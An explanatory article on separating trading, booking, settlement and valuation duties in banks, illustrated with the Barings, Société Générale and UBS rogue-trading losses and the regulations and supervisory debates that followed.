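# Separating trading, booking, settlement and valuation duties in trading firms

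## The stages of a trade and the reason for dividing them

Segregation of duties means dividing a process among several people so that nobody's ordinary work allows them "both to commit and to conceal" a fraud or a mistake, even by accident (Boyce, 2015). Banks and other firms that trade in financial markets apply this principle to each trade. A trader agrees the deal and takes the risk, and other people check the record of the deal, move the money and value the resulting position.

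Separating duties does little to stop a trader from making a foolish or forbidden trade, because the job requires the power to commit the firm's money. The firm can do far more to stop the trader from hiding such a trade. If someone else controls the records, a bad trade has a fair chance of being discovered while it is still small.

According to the Basel Committee's *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998), a draft from an international committee of banking supervisors, reviews of major losses at badly controlled banks typically find that a lack of segregation of duties was one of the main causes. Someone who runs both trading and record-keeping has access to valuable assets and can alter the figures that would reveal a loss.

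Three such losses supply most of the evidence on how the division works and fails:

- In 1995 Nick Leeson, a derivatives trader in Singapore, lost £830 million and so caused the collapse of his employer, the British bank Barings, as Moore, in *Plans of Action*, recounts.
- In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered the hidden positions of its trader Jérôme Kerviel, which cost it €4.9 billion according to Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the report of the bank's own inspectors.
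- In September 2011 the Swiss bank UBS found that Kweku Adoboli, a trader in its London branch, had lost $2.3 billion, mainly on index futures; the fullest public account is the FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), in which the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, fined the bank.

### The offices of a trading firm

Trading firms group their staff by how closely they work with the market. The front office consists of the traders and salespeople who agree trades and take risk for the firm. The back office confirms trades with the other side, settles them (exchanges the cash and securities) and keeps the records. Many firms also have a middle office, whose staff work close to the trading desk and check trades, positions and daily results. Product control is a finance team that checks each desk's daily profit and loss and the positions behind it. The control functions are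 the middle office, back office, product control, risk management, compliance and audit.

Firms divide this work differently. The Federal Reserve's *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual* (1998), a guide for American bank examiners, uses "back office" for anything from a single department to a group of units that includes accounting and risk management. It notes that some institutions have moved part of this work into a middle office. At Société Générale, the middle and back offices both belonged to an operations division separate from trading. The middle-office agent assigned to a trader recorded trades and did other administrative work for the trader, and also carried out the first checks on the trader's earnings and the size of the trader's positions.

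At UBS, by contrast, the Operations Division handled confirmations and compared records, while Product Control belonged to the Finance Division. FINMA (2012), the Swiss financial regulator, counted three separate control functions that shared oversight of Adoboli's desk with its line managers. In company treasuries, which trade to manage the company's own cash and currency needs, Boyce finds a middle office mostly in larger organisations, where it monitors limits and maintains standing data such as bank details for payments.

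A job title is therefore weak evidence of what its holder can do. Two people who "work in the middle office" at different banks may have quite different powers, so it is more useful to know which records each can create, change or approve.

### One trade, from the order to the ledger

Suppose a trader buys 1,000 futures on a share index at a price of 5,000. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a later date for a price agreed now. An index can't be delivered, so one side pays the other the change in its value in cash. Each contract has a multiplier of €10, meaning each index point is worth €10. The trade's notional value, which is the value of the shares it represents, is 1,000 × 5,000 × €10, or €50 million. The firm does not pay this amount, but it gains or loses €10,000 for every point the index moves, so a 1% fall (50 points) costs it €500,000.

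**Execution.** Before dealing, the trader should check that the trade fits within the firm's limits. The order then goes to the exchange, which matches it with a seller. The exchange's clearing house stands between them, so that each side owes money to the clearing house and neither has to rely on the other. Many firms reach the clearing house through a broker. The firm's record of the trade is the trader's blotter, a running list of deals and the resulting position. The exchange keeps its own record of the time, price and quantity, which nobody at the firm can edit.

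**Booking.** Someone must enter the trade's date and time, instrument, amount, price, counterparty and settlement date in the firm's systems. The Federal Reserve describes two ways to do this. In the older one, the trader writes a ticket and someone carries it to the back office, which types it in. With more automated systems, the front office enters the trade on screen and the back office verifies the details before final acceptance. Either way, the first version of the firm's record comes from the trader, which is why the later stages matter. A trade may also need more than one entry. At UBS, a futures trade with an outside party went into both a futures settlement system and the front office's risk system, and the two records could differ.

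**Confirmation.** The back office agrees the terms with the other side. When two banks deal directly, each has its own record of the trade, and Boyce describes software that matches the two records and sends the result to both banks. For the futures in this example, the statement from the clearing house or the clearing broker serves the same purpose. It should show a purchase of 1,000 contracts at 5,000. If the firm's system shows 900 contracts, a price of 5,010, or no trade at all, the back office has found a break, which is a mismatch between two records that should agree.

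**Settlement.** For futures, the firm first places a deposit, called initial margin, with the clearing house, then pays each day's loss or receives each day's gain in cash. If the index closes at 4,950, the firm owes €500,000. Moore advises that someone outside the front office should pay such a margin call, account for it and report the position to management. In Boyce's example of a currency deal, a back-office manager approves the payment and a back-office administrator releases it to a bank account fixed in advance. Settlement leaves a payment instruction at the firm and a statement at the bank showing that the €500,000 was paid.

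**Valuation.** Traders may value a position to follow their own results, risk managers to estimate what could go wrong, and controllers to produce the official profit and loss. The Federal Reserve accepts all three but wants the accounting valuation to use prices from sources independent of the trader. This is easy for futures because the exchange publishes a closing price. Product control can multiply the 50-point fall by 1,000 contracts and by €10, then compare the result with the loss the desk reported.

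**Entry in the accounts.** The last step records the result in the firm's ledgers, which here should show a loss of €500,000 and an equal fall in cash. Accounting staff, or the back office in some firms, make the entries and check the cash figure against the bank's statement.

Of these records, only those from the exchange or clearing house, the counterparty and the bank originate outside the firm. Employees enter the rest. The outside records are valuable because a trader cannot rewrite them, but they lose that value if the trader is the one who explains them.

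In November 2007, the German derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to Société Générale twice about Kerviel's trading. In one question, Eurex mentioned purchases of 6,000 futures on the DAX, the main German share index, within two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion. The department that dealt with the letters passed Kerviel's explanations to his manager for verification, but the manager did not react. The bank had checked independent information from the exchange against the word of the person it concerned.

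### What one person could hide

Take the same trade and let the index fall to 4,900. The firm has now lost 100 points on 1,000 contracts, or €1 million.

If the trader controls every stage, he can keep that loss out of the firm's books entirely. He enters an invented sale of 1,000 contracts at 5,000, which cancels the real purchase, so the system shows no position and no loss. He then confirms the invented sale himself. The clearing house still reports that the firm owns 1,000 contracts, but he receives the statement and files it away. The clearing house also requires €1 million in margin. He pays it from the firm's account and records it in the ledger as money owed by a client, so the accounts show an asset instead of a loss. Because no limit applies to a position missing from the books, he can buy another 1,000 contracts in the hope of recovering the money.

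The €1 million has still left the bank, and if the index keeps falling, more will follow until somebody asks where it is going. Moore repeats the description of Barings as "haemorrhaging" cash in the months before it collapsed. He also writes that when Barings' internal auditors reviewed Leeson's activities in 1994, management reportedly said, as small operations often do, that there was too little scale or work to justify separating the duties. On the arithmetic above, this is a poor argument, because the amount one person can lose depends on the size of the positions, and a very small office can hold very large ones.

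If the trader keeps only execution and booking, he can still enter the same invented sale, and the firm's system will look just as clean for a few hours. But the clearing statement now goes to a back-office clerk, who sees 1,000 contracts on the statement, none in the system, and a demand for €1 million that no recorded position explains. The trader has to give the clerk a believable explanation or invent a trade for which nobody yet expects a confirmation, as Kerviel did with trades that started at a later date. He can hide the loss only until someone compares the two records and rejects his explanation.

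A trader who controls both execution and valuation can misstate only the price, because other people have booked the purchase correctly and the clearing statement agrees with it. Suppose he values the contracts at 5,000 when they are worth 4,900. With a listed future, this has little chance of working, because anyone can look up the closing price, and €1 million in cash has gone out against a reported loss of zero. With a privately negotiated contract that has no public price and pays nothing for several years, the same false valuation could stand for a long time. How much a pair of duties allows someone to hide therefore depends partly on the product, and above all on whether someone else still receives an outside record.

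### Stopping a false entry and finding one

Some of these checks prevent false entries from being recorded, and others detect them afterwards. Back-office verification before final acceptance is preventive, as is a payment system that sends money only to accounts fixed in advance. Comparing the firm's position with the clearing house's statement is detective, because the false entry has already been in the system for hours or days by the time a clerk sees the mismatch.

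Prevention has limits in a trading firm because a trade takes seconds to complete and binds the firm at once. In Boyce's example, the system tests each deal against the firm's limits. Boyce says the test would ideally come before the deal, but that this may not be practical. If every booking has to wait for a second person to check it, the firm's risk figures are also out of date in the meantime. Firms therefore let many entries through and rely on finding the bad ones soon.

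How soon a check runs matters a great deal. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 Kerviel bought index futures worth €49 billion, 980 times the invented trade. A 1% fall in the indices would have cost €490 million. The bank discovered the position on 20 January and sold it over the next three days at a loss of €6.4 billion. It reported a loss of €4.9 billion, after subtracting Kerviel's concealed profit of €1.5 billion from 2007. A check that runs only at the end of the month could have missed the whole episode.

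Detection also depends on how people interpret a break, and most breaks are innocent. Boyce argues that catching mistakes is the more important use of segregation for most organisations, because someone will eventually make one in work this complicated. A trader who types 100 instead of 1,000 produces a break of 900 contracts, and so does a trader who is hiding 900 contracts. The clerk cannot tell the two apart from the number alone, and someone who has cleared hundreds of typing errors will tend to expect another.

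UBS's detective controls picked up part of what Adoboli was doing. From mid-July 2011 until he reversed the position in August, one of his invented trades appeared as an exception in the Operations Division's daily comparison of records. A junior member of the division had asked him about the breaks and accepted his explanation.

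## Deciding which duties to separate

A firm can divide the work on its trades into eight duties. Five follow the stages of a trade: executing it, booking it, confirming it, releasing payments for it and valuing the position. The sixth is reconciling, which means comparing two records of the same thing and finding the reason for any difference. The other two are easy to forget because nobody performs them trade by trade. They are maintaining the data that every trade relies on, including counterparties' bank details and the prices used for valuation, and administering access to the systems, which means deciding what each account can do.

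Eight duties make 28 possible pairs, and some are fairly harmless. The table lists the pairs that matter most, assuming one person holds both duties and acts alone.

| Duties held by one person | What that person could do |
|---|---|
| Executing and booking | Leave a losing trade out of the system, or cancel it with an invented one |
| Executing and confirming | Vouch for an invented trade, or suppress the other side's objection to a false record |
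| Executing and releasing payments | Pay the margin on a hidden position and so keep it open |
| Executing and valuing | Overstate the price of a position that has no public price |
| Executing and reconciling | Clear the break that would reveal a hidden position |
| Executing and maintaining data | Set up a fictitious counterparty, or change the price used to value a losing trade |
| Booking and confirming | Invent a trade and mark it as agreed |
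| Booking and releasing payments | Book a trade that never took place and pay out money for it |
| Booking and reconciling | Adjust the firm's record so that it matches the outside one on the day of the check |
| Confirming and maintaining data | Send a confirmation to a false address and answer it |
| Releasing payments and maintaining data | Replace a counterparty's bank details and collect the payment |
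| Releasing payments and reconciling | Send money out and explain away the gap on the bank statement |
| Reconciling and maintaining data | Redirect a payment that a colleague will release, then close the query about it |
| Valuing and maintaining data | Alter the price that other people use to check the valuation |
| Administering access and any other duty | Grant oneself the missing half of any pair above, use it, and remove it again |

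In most of these pairs, one duty commits the firm or moves its money, and the other produces the evidence that someone else would check.

A firm can also use the table to work out the fewest people it needs. Suppose it lets traders book their own deals and relies on later checks to catch false entries. Executing, releasing payments, reconciling, maintaining data and administering access all conflict with one another, so they need five different people. The trader also does the booking, and the person who reconciles can also confirm and value, so five is the minimum, although none of them needs to do this work full time. Some firms even split a single duty, as with approving and releasing the payment in Boyce's currency deal.

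### Barings in Singapore

Barings shows what can happen when duties are barely divided. Its subsidiary Barings Futures traded on the Singapore International Monetary Exchange (SIMEX), and Nick Leeson became its general manager and head trader in 1992. He was authorised to arbitrage Japanese futures that traded at slightly different prices in Singapore and Osaka, buying on the cheaper exchange and selling the same amount on the other. His managers saw little risk in this because the two positions offset each other. Leeson instead made large one-way bets on Japanese shares and interest rates, and recorded them in account 88888.

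He could hide these bets because he also ran the back office. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the official inquiry, reports that he had the final say on payments, confirmations, reconciliations, accounting entries and position reports. Shale reported in the magazine *Euromoney* that he had also developed and installed the back-office system. Leeson held nearly every duty in the table, either personally or through staff who answered to him.

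On 20 January 1995, for instance, account 88888 bought 6,984 share-index futures from the account that held the authorised arbitrage. The price on the exchange floor was 18,950, but the settlement system showed an average of 19,019. Each index point was worth ¥500 per contract, so the extra 69 points moved about ¥240 million of profit (69 × 6,984 × ¥500) into the authorised account and left a matching loss in account 88888. Leeson would tell the settlement staff to split such a trade into several smaller ones and change the prices. A clerk who did not report to him could have checked these entries against the exchange's record and refused to make them.

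Leeson also influenced the reporting systems. In July 1992 he asked a systems consultant to drop account 88888 from the daily reports that Singapore sent to London. The account still appeared in a file of margin figures sent to London, but nobody there analysed it.

Barings' internal auditors objected to this arrangement in August 1994. They called Leeson's control of both offices "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. As *Not Just One Man* recounts, they recommended taking four duties away from him:

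- supervising the back-office staff;
- signing cheques;
- signing off the reconciliations with SIMEX;
- signing off the bank reconciliations.

Simon Jones, a director of the Singapore subsidiary, told the auditors that Leeson would give up these duties "with immediate effect", but Leeson gave up none of them. The auditors had also asked for a suitably experienced person to run the back office, but senior managers thought there was too little work to justify one. Nobody senior in London checked whether the Singapore office had made the changes. The Independent reported that the head of the Singapore office recognised in early February 1995, about three weeks before the bank collapsed, that someone else should take over part of Leeson's settlement role.

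The delay cost Barings far more than a manager's salary. Presenting the inquiry's findings to Parliament, Britain's finance minister, Kenneth Clarke, put the cumulative loss at more than £20 million by the end of 1993, more than £200 million by the end of 1994 and £827 million after the collapse (Hansard, 1995). About three-quarters of the loss therefore arose after 1994, at least four months after the auditors' warning. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts the group's capital at about £350 million at the end of 1994, so Barings might have survived if someone had found the losses then.

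The Board of Banking Supervision, a body attached to the Bank of England, investigated the collapse of Barings and published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* in July 1995. The Board blamed unauthorised trading that went undetected through "a failure of management and other internal controls of the most basic kind", as quoted in The Independent. It did not attribute the collapse to the complexity of futures and options. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's summary, the main failure was that several people did not do their jobs properly, and one of the five lessons for managers was that any effective control system depends on a clear segregation of duties.

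The Board's inquiry could not determine Leeson's motives or whether he acted alone. He declined to cooperate, and legal obstacles kept the inquiry from obtaining some documents in Singapore. His solicitors called its conclusions inaccurate but gave no details. These gaps do little to weaken the finding about duties, because Barings' own auditors had described the same arrangement six months before the collapse.

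Others had less excuse for missing the lack of segregation. The subsidiary's outside auditor, Coopers and Lybrand Singapore, judged its controls satisfactory for 1994, which Clarke found hard to reconcile with that lack. Jones told the inquiry that his role in the subsidiary was only administrative. But a disciplinary tribunal later held that, as a director, he was ultimately responsible for reviewing and deciding on the subsidiary's controls, according to Accountancy Age's *JDS reprimands Barings' FD* (2002).

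### What makes a check independent

Barings' offices in London and Tokyo supplied the cash for Leeson's margin payments, including US$835 million in the first two months of 1995. Some of the people there did not work for Leeson and could have stopped him, but London sent whatever he asked for, so executing trades and releasing money were separate duties only on the organisation chart.

The first requirement for a useful check is therefore that the second person has a separate reporting line. Boyce says that different people should perform front-office and back-office roles and report to different managers. Leeson's settlement clerks failed this test because they reported to Leeson, whose trades they recorded. Separate reporting lines can also meet too low in the firm. If the head of trading supervises both the trader and the back-office manager, a dispute between them goes to someone whose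 results depend on the trader.

Pay can undermine a separate reporting line. Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million after setting aside the same amount for bonuses, but they left out £185 million of losses in Singapore. Gordon Brown, the opposition's finance spokesman, cited the inquiry when he said that senior executives' pay depended heavily on profits from derivatives. Even an honest person whose bonus would shrink if they found a loss has a reason to accept a comforting explanation of it.

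Checkers also need information that does not come through the person they are checking. London relied on Singapore's own breakdown of each request for money. In February 1995 a settlements clerk from London discovered that the breakdown was meaningless because a clerk in Singapore took the total for the day and made up the individual figures to reach it. If London had calculated the margin itself with the method that exchanges use, it would have seen that Leeson was asking for far too much. Independent information did reach Singapore in January, when SIMEX wrote about a margin shortfall of about US$116 million in account 88888, but Jones let Leeson draft the reply.

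Finally, a checker must be able to refuse a request. For months, Singapore had usually split its dollar requests evenly between Barings' own positions and those of its clients, which was hardly possible for genuine positions. A manager in London's treasury department recalled that the reaction there was "this cannot be right". The group treasurer also distrusted the information, but he blamed poor bookkeeping and planned a visit while the payments continued. These employees had a separate reporting line and enough information to be suspicious, but they either lacked the authority to withhold the money or did not think they had it.

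A second check catches more false entries when it is independent of the first. Suppose that a firm's systems contain 1,000 false entries and that two checks each miss 10% of the false entries they examine. The first check misses 100. If the second is independent, it misses 10 of those 100, or 1% of the original number. If the second checker instead asks how the first one cleared each entry and always accepts the answer, all 100 get through, or 10%. If the second checker accepts the explanation for half of the 100 entries and checks the other half properly, 50 from the first half and 5 from the second get through, for a total of 55, or 5.5%.

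The chance that both checks miss an entry is the chance that the first misses it multiplied by the chance that the second misses an entry the first has already missed. If the second check misses 10% of all entries, a firm can use 10% as the second number only if the two checks are independent.

Two checkers who work separately can still miss the same things. If both look for trades without a confirmation, both will miss an invented trade whose confirmation is not yet due. Unlike someone who makes a typing error, a trader who knows the checks can choose the kind of entry that neither will catch, so the 1% figure is optimistic for fraud. A second check adds most when it uses a different record. After a check on confirmations, for example, comparing cash with the bank's statement is more useful than checking the same confirmations again.

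### What the rules require

International standards call for this division in broad terms. Under the Basel Committee's final 1998 framework, banks should segregate duties appropriately and avoid giving staff conflicting responsibilities. They should also identify and reduce areas of potential conflict, and have someone independent monitor them. The Committee's *Core Principles* for banking supervision, last revised in 2024, are more specific about what to separate: committing the bank, paying out its funds and accounting for its assets and liabilities. The Committee's papers are not law, and national supervisors decide how to apply them.

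The most detailed European text on the subject is *Guidelines on the management of operational risks in market-related activities* (2010). The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which brought together the European Union's national supervisors, published it after the loss at Société Générale. The guidelines apply to all institutions and contain 17 principles on governance, internal controls and reporting. National supervisors were to implement them by the end of June 2011, on a "comply or explain" basis. An operational risk manager quoted in Risk.net's *Cebs issues finalised guidelines on op risk in market activities* thought the text left "wiggle room" for national regulators to go further.

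The 2010 CEBS *Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities* appear to still apply, although CEBS no longer exists. Its legal successor, the European Banking Authority (EBA), lists them as final on its website. In answer to a question about different CEBS guidelines, on large exposures, the EBA also held that CEBS guidelines apply unless expressly repealed. In October 2023 an individual asked whether the same reasoning covers the 2010 guidelines. The EBA rejected the question in April 2024 because it considered that the earlier answer had already dealt with the matter, so a bank has to infer that the 2010 guidelines apply from an answer about large exposures.

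Two other rules directly bind narrower groups of firms. EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which took effect in January 2018, covers investment firms that use algorithms to trade. These firms must separate the tasks of trading desks from those of supporting functions, including risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. Regulation 23.600 of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which dates from 2012, applies to swap dealers and other major participants in the market for swaps, which are private contracts to exchange payments. Each of these firms must have a risk management unit that is independent of its trading unit and reports directly to senior management. It must also value its positions using data that come from, or are verified by, sources independent of the traders.

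None of these texts is as specific as the table of pairs above. They require an outcome or a general structure and leave the firm to decide who does what. The firm must then set its system permissions to match.

### What banks objected to in 2010

CEBS published its draft in December 2009 and received thirteen responses. At a public hearing in March 2010, bankers mostly accepted the principles but objected to the detail. John Whittaker, who ran operational risk at Barclays, said in Risk.net's *Banks urge Cebs to rethink operational risk guidelines*, "It gets dangerous when regulators start telling banks how they should structure themselves". Bernd Rummel of the CEBS secretariat answered that, without detail, supervisors in different countries would interpret the principles differently.

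In the draft, banks were to "guarantee" the segregation of duties. CEBS's *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010) records that respondents asked for "provide for" instead, because nobody can guarantee segregation, and that CEBS agreed. The respondents were right, since two employees can collude and one can borrow another's password. But the softer wording also makes it easier for a bank to point to an organisation chart as proof of compliance. Barings could have produced a similar chart in August 1994, when Jones said that Leeson would stop performing the four duties. A supervisor applying the "provide for" wording therefore needs to ask what each person has actually done since the chart was drawn up.

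CEBS also made a concession that may matter more in practice. Its draft principle on confirmation, settlement and reconciliation had assigned some work to a unit independent of both the front office and the back office. CEBS deleted this requirement after respondents said it was unclear to whom such a unit would report. Yet *Not Just One Man* describes such units as common in trading houses at the time of the Barings collapse. They are most useful where traders have influence over the back office, because the back office's own reconciliations may then be unreliable.

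Respondents also proposed that risk managers should have the power to reverse trades. CEBS replied that the head of risk should have a strong position but did not explicitly require this power. That seems reasonable, because reversing a trade means making another one, so the risk manager would be executing trades as well as checking them. Letting a checker block a payment or a new trade avoids that problem.

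### Firms with too few people

Some small firms cannot employ the minimum of five people, and a rule that ignored this would either close them or lead them to produce false paperwork. CEBS answered this objection with the principle of proportionality, which lets smaller and simpler institutions implement the guidelines in a less sophisticated way. For company treasuries, Boyce considers it perfectly acceptable for finance staff, and sometimes key operational staff, to perform some front-office or back-office tasks if they understand their role. In a three-person treasury, for example, an accountant from elsewhere in the company can do the bank reconciliation so that the dealer is not involved in it.

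Where even that is impossible, a firm needs compensating controls, which are checks that substitute for fully separating duties. The owner can receive statements directly from the clearing broker and the bank, and read them before hearing the trader's explanation. The broker can set a position limit that only the owner may raise. An outside accountant can reconcile the records, although a monthly visit may come too late. These measures are weaker than separating the duties, but they keep the trader from controlling the outside records and the size of the risk.

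Leeway is better based on how much a unit could lose before anyone outside it noticed than on its headcount, as Barings showed. The bank's Singapore unit reported almost half of the group's profit for 1994, and at the end of February 1995 it held futures with a notional value of US$27 billion, about 44 times the bank's reported capital of US$615 million. A firm with two employees and a strict limit at its broker may deserve more leeway than a large bank's tiny branch that can draw on the whole group's cash.

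### Whether division scatters knowledge

The second objection comes mainly from large banks. They have enough people to separate duties, but may divide the work so finely that nobody understands a whole trade. Some respondents told CEBS that organising control functions along business lines could help, because staff would know the business they check. Others said the back office cannot resolve a disputed confirmation without asking the desk that made the trade.

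Past losses support part of this. CEBS accepted that some of the weaknesses in earlier rogue trading cases came from fragmented control functions. At Barings, the supervision of Leeson was also fragmented. Jones and the head of the Singapore office both denied operational responsibility for him, while the global head of equity derivatives and a manager in Tokyo each thought the other supervised his daily trading. The three control functions at UBS did not prevent Adoboli's loss.

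CEBS responded by letting banks arrange their control units alongside the business if they leave no gaps between the units. One respondent suggested that banks do this by naming an owner for each key process, writing down what each control unit covers, and making sure that someone can see the results of all the checks together. CEBS also clarified that control functions may ask the business for help with confirmations but remain accountable for the process. A clerk can therefore ask a trader why a record differs, but should settle the matter with evidence from the counterparty.

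This answers most of the objection. Every pair of duties in the table involves changing a record, approving something or moving money, so a firm can separate them without restricting who can see the records. A product controller who can read the trade entry, the confirmation, the margin payment and the valuation, but can't alter any of them, can see the whole trade and has very little ability to hide one. Such people are expensive because they need to understand the product about as well as the trader does. If the firm organises them by desk to build that knowledge, they will work all day beside the traders they check, and may come to accept what the traders tell them without verifying it.

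## Keeping the booking and settlement record out of traders' control

A controller who sits beside a trader all day will find it easier to doubt him if the trade record comes from another source. The firm can get that record from outside the firm where possible, and have operations staff protect it from the time of the trade until the cash has moved.

### From the exchange's report to the payment

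The firm should capture trades directly from the exchange or clearing house wherever it can. For the 1,000 index futures in the earlier example, the firm's system can create the entry from the exchange's electronic report, and the trader only has to choose the portfolio. The firm should also calculate risk from this entry, because a correct settlement record is little help if managers measure risk from a list that the trader keeps.

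A privately negotiated contract has no exchange report, so someone has to enter it by hand and confirmation matters more. An operations employee should send the terms to the counterparty, using contact details the firm already holds, and the reply should come directly to that employee. A confirmation forwarded by the trader proves very little, since he could have written it himself. Operations should also confirm the trade on the day the trader enters it, even if the contract doesn't start for months.

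Late, amended and cancelled entries need approval from someone outside the desk. Once two parties have agreed a trade, neither can cancel it alone, so a genuine cancellation normally leaves a trace outside the firm, such as a message from the counterparty agreeing to it. If the trader mistyped an entry, the correct entry should match an outside record. The approver should see either the evidence of cancellation or the matching entry before agreeing to the change, and the system should keep the original entry. Approving every small correction in advance would be slow on a busy desk, so a firm can let these through and review them later the same day. It then has to count them for each trader, because many small corrections can hide as much as one large one.

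Finally, only operations staff should be able to change settlement details or release cash, and releasing cash should take two people. One prepares the payment from the clearing house's statement, and the other compares it with the positions in the firm's books before sending it. Checking only that the payment equals the clearing house's demand adds little. In the example, the payment would pass that check because the firm does owe €500,000, but the second person still needs to find out which position lost the money.

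### The time before anyone checks

If a trader can both book and cancel trades, he controls the record until someone independent checks it. Suppose the index has fallen from 5,000 to 4,950, and the trader wants to hide the loss on his 1,000 futures. He enters an invented forward sale of €50 million of the same index at 5,000, starting in 30 days. A forward is the privately negotiated equivalent of a future, and the two sides may pay nothing before the agreed date.

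| | Position at the agreed price | Gain or loss after the fall | Cash that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real purchase of futures | +€50 million | −€500,000 | −€500,000 |
| False forward sale | −€50 million | +€500,000 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | −€500,000 |

The trader now reports no risk and no loss, but €500,000 has left the bank. A clerk who noticed this could not conclude that anything was wrong, because a genuine forward would produce the same figures. The firm would have a gain of €500,000 that the counterparty did not yet have to pay. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to ask the counterparty whether it agreed to the trade.

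Suppose a trader enters a forward that starts in 30 days, and operations staff ask for confirmation five days before the start date. He then has 25 days in which nobody will check the trade. On day 24 he cancels it and enters a new forward, which also starts in 30 days. If he keeps doing this, about 15 entries would cover a whole year, and none would reach the confirmation stage.

Confirming on the first day closes most of this gap. When a counterparty is slow to reply, the firm can also calculate the trader's position without any unconfirmed trades that reduce it. In the example, this would show €50 million of risk from the start. It would also overstate honest traders' risk, because their new hedges would not count until they were confirmed. Those traders would complain, but they would also have a reason to press for quick confirmations.

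### The false trades at Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel used this gap from July 2005 until January 2008. In May 2008, Société Générale's inspectors reported 947 false trades that offset his real positions and the gains or losses on them. They also found 115 other false trades that hid gains or losses he had already realised by closing a position, and nine false valuation provisions. They compiled the list of 947 largely from trades Kerviel had cancelled, and did not claim it was complete.

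Kerviel needed each false trade to be in the system when the bank calculated his risk and gone before anyone tried to confirm or settle it. He achieved this mainly through his choice of counterparty. In 743 of the 947 trades, the counterparty was only a placeholder. The front office's system accepted labels such as "pending" for trades whose counterparty was not yet in the client database, and it inserted "null" if the user left the field empty. The system included these trades in the risk figures but did not pass them to the back office or the accounts, so they could offset a real position on paper without anyone in the back office expecting to settle them. The label "null" appears on 358 of the trades. A few of these may have been ordinary booking errors, but the inspectors thought there were far too many for errors to explain most of them.

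Another 202 trades named a counterparty within the group, nearly always ClickOptions, a wholly owned subsidiary. The bank did not confirm internal trades, and compared its positions with those of ClickOptions only once a month. Kerviel cancelled the trades before or during the comparison. The remaining two of the 947 trades named Deutsche Bank.

Kerviel also often used deferred start dates. Following normal market practice, the bank confirmed such trades only a few days before they started, which gave him weeks to replace them. For a few trades he named as the counterparty a small outside firm that had no collateral agreement with the bank. Such an agreement requires each side to hand over cash or securities as its losses grow, so a counterparty that had one might have asked why it was receiving demands for a trade it did not recognise.

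About two-thirds of the 947 trades purported to be futures on share indices, which is surprising because outside records are easiest to obtain for futures. The exchange had no record of these trades, but the placeholders mostly kept them out of the systems that the back office compared with the clearer's records.

The 115 trades worked differently. On 1 March 2007 Kerviel recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in SolarWorld, a German solar company, at €63 each, and a sale of the same number at €53. On paper he paid €142.8 million and received €120.1 million, a loss of €22.7 million. The purchase and sale left him with no SolarWorld position that could breach a limit. A price check could easily have caught the pair, because the prices differed by 16% and at least one must have been far from the market price.

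A trader might seem to have no reason to invent a loss. But Kerviel sometimes made large profits that his permitted trading could not explain, and he needed to hide those too. The inspectors estimated how much false trades changed the results of one of his main portfolios in early 2007:

| Month | Estimated real result | Effect of false trades | Result Kerviel reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | −€15.7 million | +€16.3 million | €0.6 million |
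| February | +€45.0 million | −€44.0 million | €1.0 million |
| March | −€27.8 million | +€29.3 million | €1.4 million |

False SolarWorld trades lowered the February result by €22.6 million and raised the March result by the same amount, when the trader needed a gain. Anyone who saw only the last column would have thought the business was small and growing steadily.

### The checks that did not exist

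In Kerviel's area of trading, the bank had no check on cancelled or amended trades, trades with deferred start dates, trades with placeholder counterparties, or positions with a large face value. Société Générale's inspectors thought that analysing these would probably have exposed the fraud. They were very likely right about cancellations, since a plain list of cancelled trades would have included most of the 947.

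Cash payments gave the bank a separate chance to detect Kerviel's hidden position, because his real futures required deposits and margin payments. These went to FIMAT, the bank subsidiary that cleared its futures trades. The futures back office made combined payments for many traders, and its staff checked that the amounts FIMAT claimed matched those in the bank's own accounting system. The amounts could match even while Kerviel was hiding his position, because the futures were real. Nobody in the back office was responsible for checking whether the amounts made sense.

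Between 1 and 18 January 2008, the bank ran short of bonds to use as deposits, and the back office made up the difference with five cash payments of more than €500 million each. It had made only one such payment in all of 2007. None of the five payments triggered an alert because there was no alert threshold for payment size.

FIMAT's daily statements also broke down the required deposits by account. One account was used only for Kerviel's main group of portfolios and would have revealed the size of his positions, but the middle-office team that covered the deposits did not know whose account it was. From April 2007 his trading generated on average a quarter of the net deposits that the bank's equity derivatives division had to place with FIMAT in Frankfurt, and up to 60% in early November. A monthly spreadsheet showed what these deposits cost each group of portfolios, but the middle office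 sent it only to a manager five levels above Kerviel, who was too senior to study such details.

The daily margin payments would have been harder to interpret. For the period before mid-January 2008, the inspectors could find no direct link between the total payments to FIMAT and the gains or losses on Kerviel's futures, because the total also reflected everyone else's trading. An alert on the total might have missed him throughout 2007, but a breakdown by account could have shown large cash flows with no matching position in his reported figures. In the running example, the €500,000 is obvious only if someone sees it separately from the bank's other margin payments.

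### Why the staff who noticed problems let them go

Staff in the control functions questioned Kerviel's trades many times. Société Générale's inspectors found 74 alerts, which they defined as email exchanges that involved a control function and revealed an anomaly in his trades. Of these, 39 were directly linked to the fraud, and investigating them further might have exposed it.

Some of these anomalies were large or odd. In May 2007, the middle office found a trade that matured on a Saturday, when markets are closed. In June, accounting staff found that the bank's results and those of ClickOptions differed by €1.1 billion on one set of Kerviel's trades and by €0.5 billion on another. In July, operations staff found a €7 billion trade with a placeholder as its counterparty.

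Yet the inspectors found only three cases in which staff failed to follow procedures that could have revealed the fraud. In most of the other cases, employees were required to resolve a difference between two records. Kerviel could do this immediately by cancelling or amending the false trade, which completed the employee's task but also removed the evidence.

Comparing the firm's records with the clearer's should prevent a trader from booking fictitious futures trades. In February 2007, this comparison showed the back office a discrepancy in a Kerviel trade that inspectors later identified as false. But a middle-office employee emailed to say that the trade would be cancelled, and the back office accepted this. The clerk had a good opportunity to expose the trade by asking when FIMAT had executed it, because nobody could have given a time.

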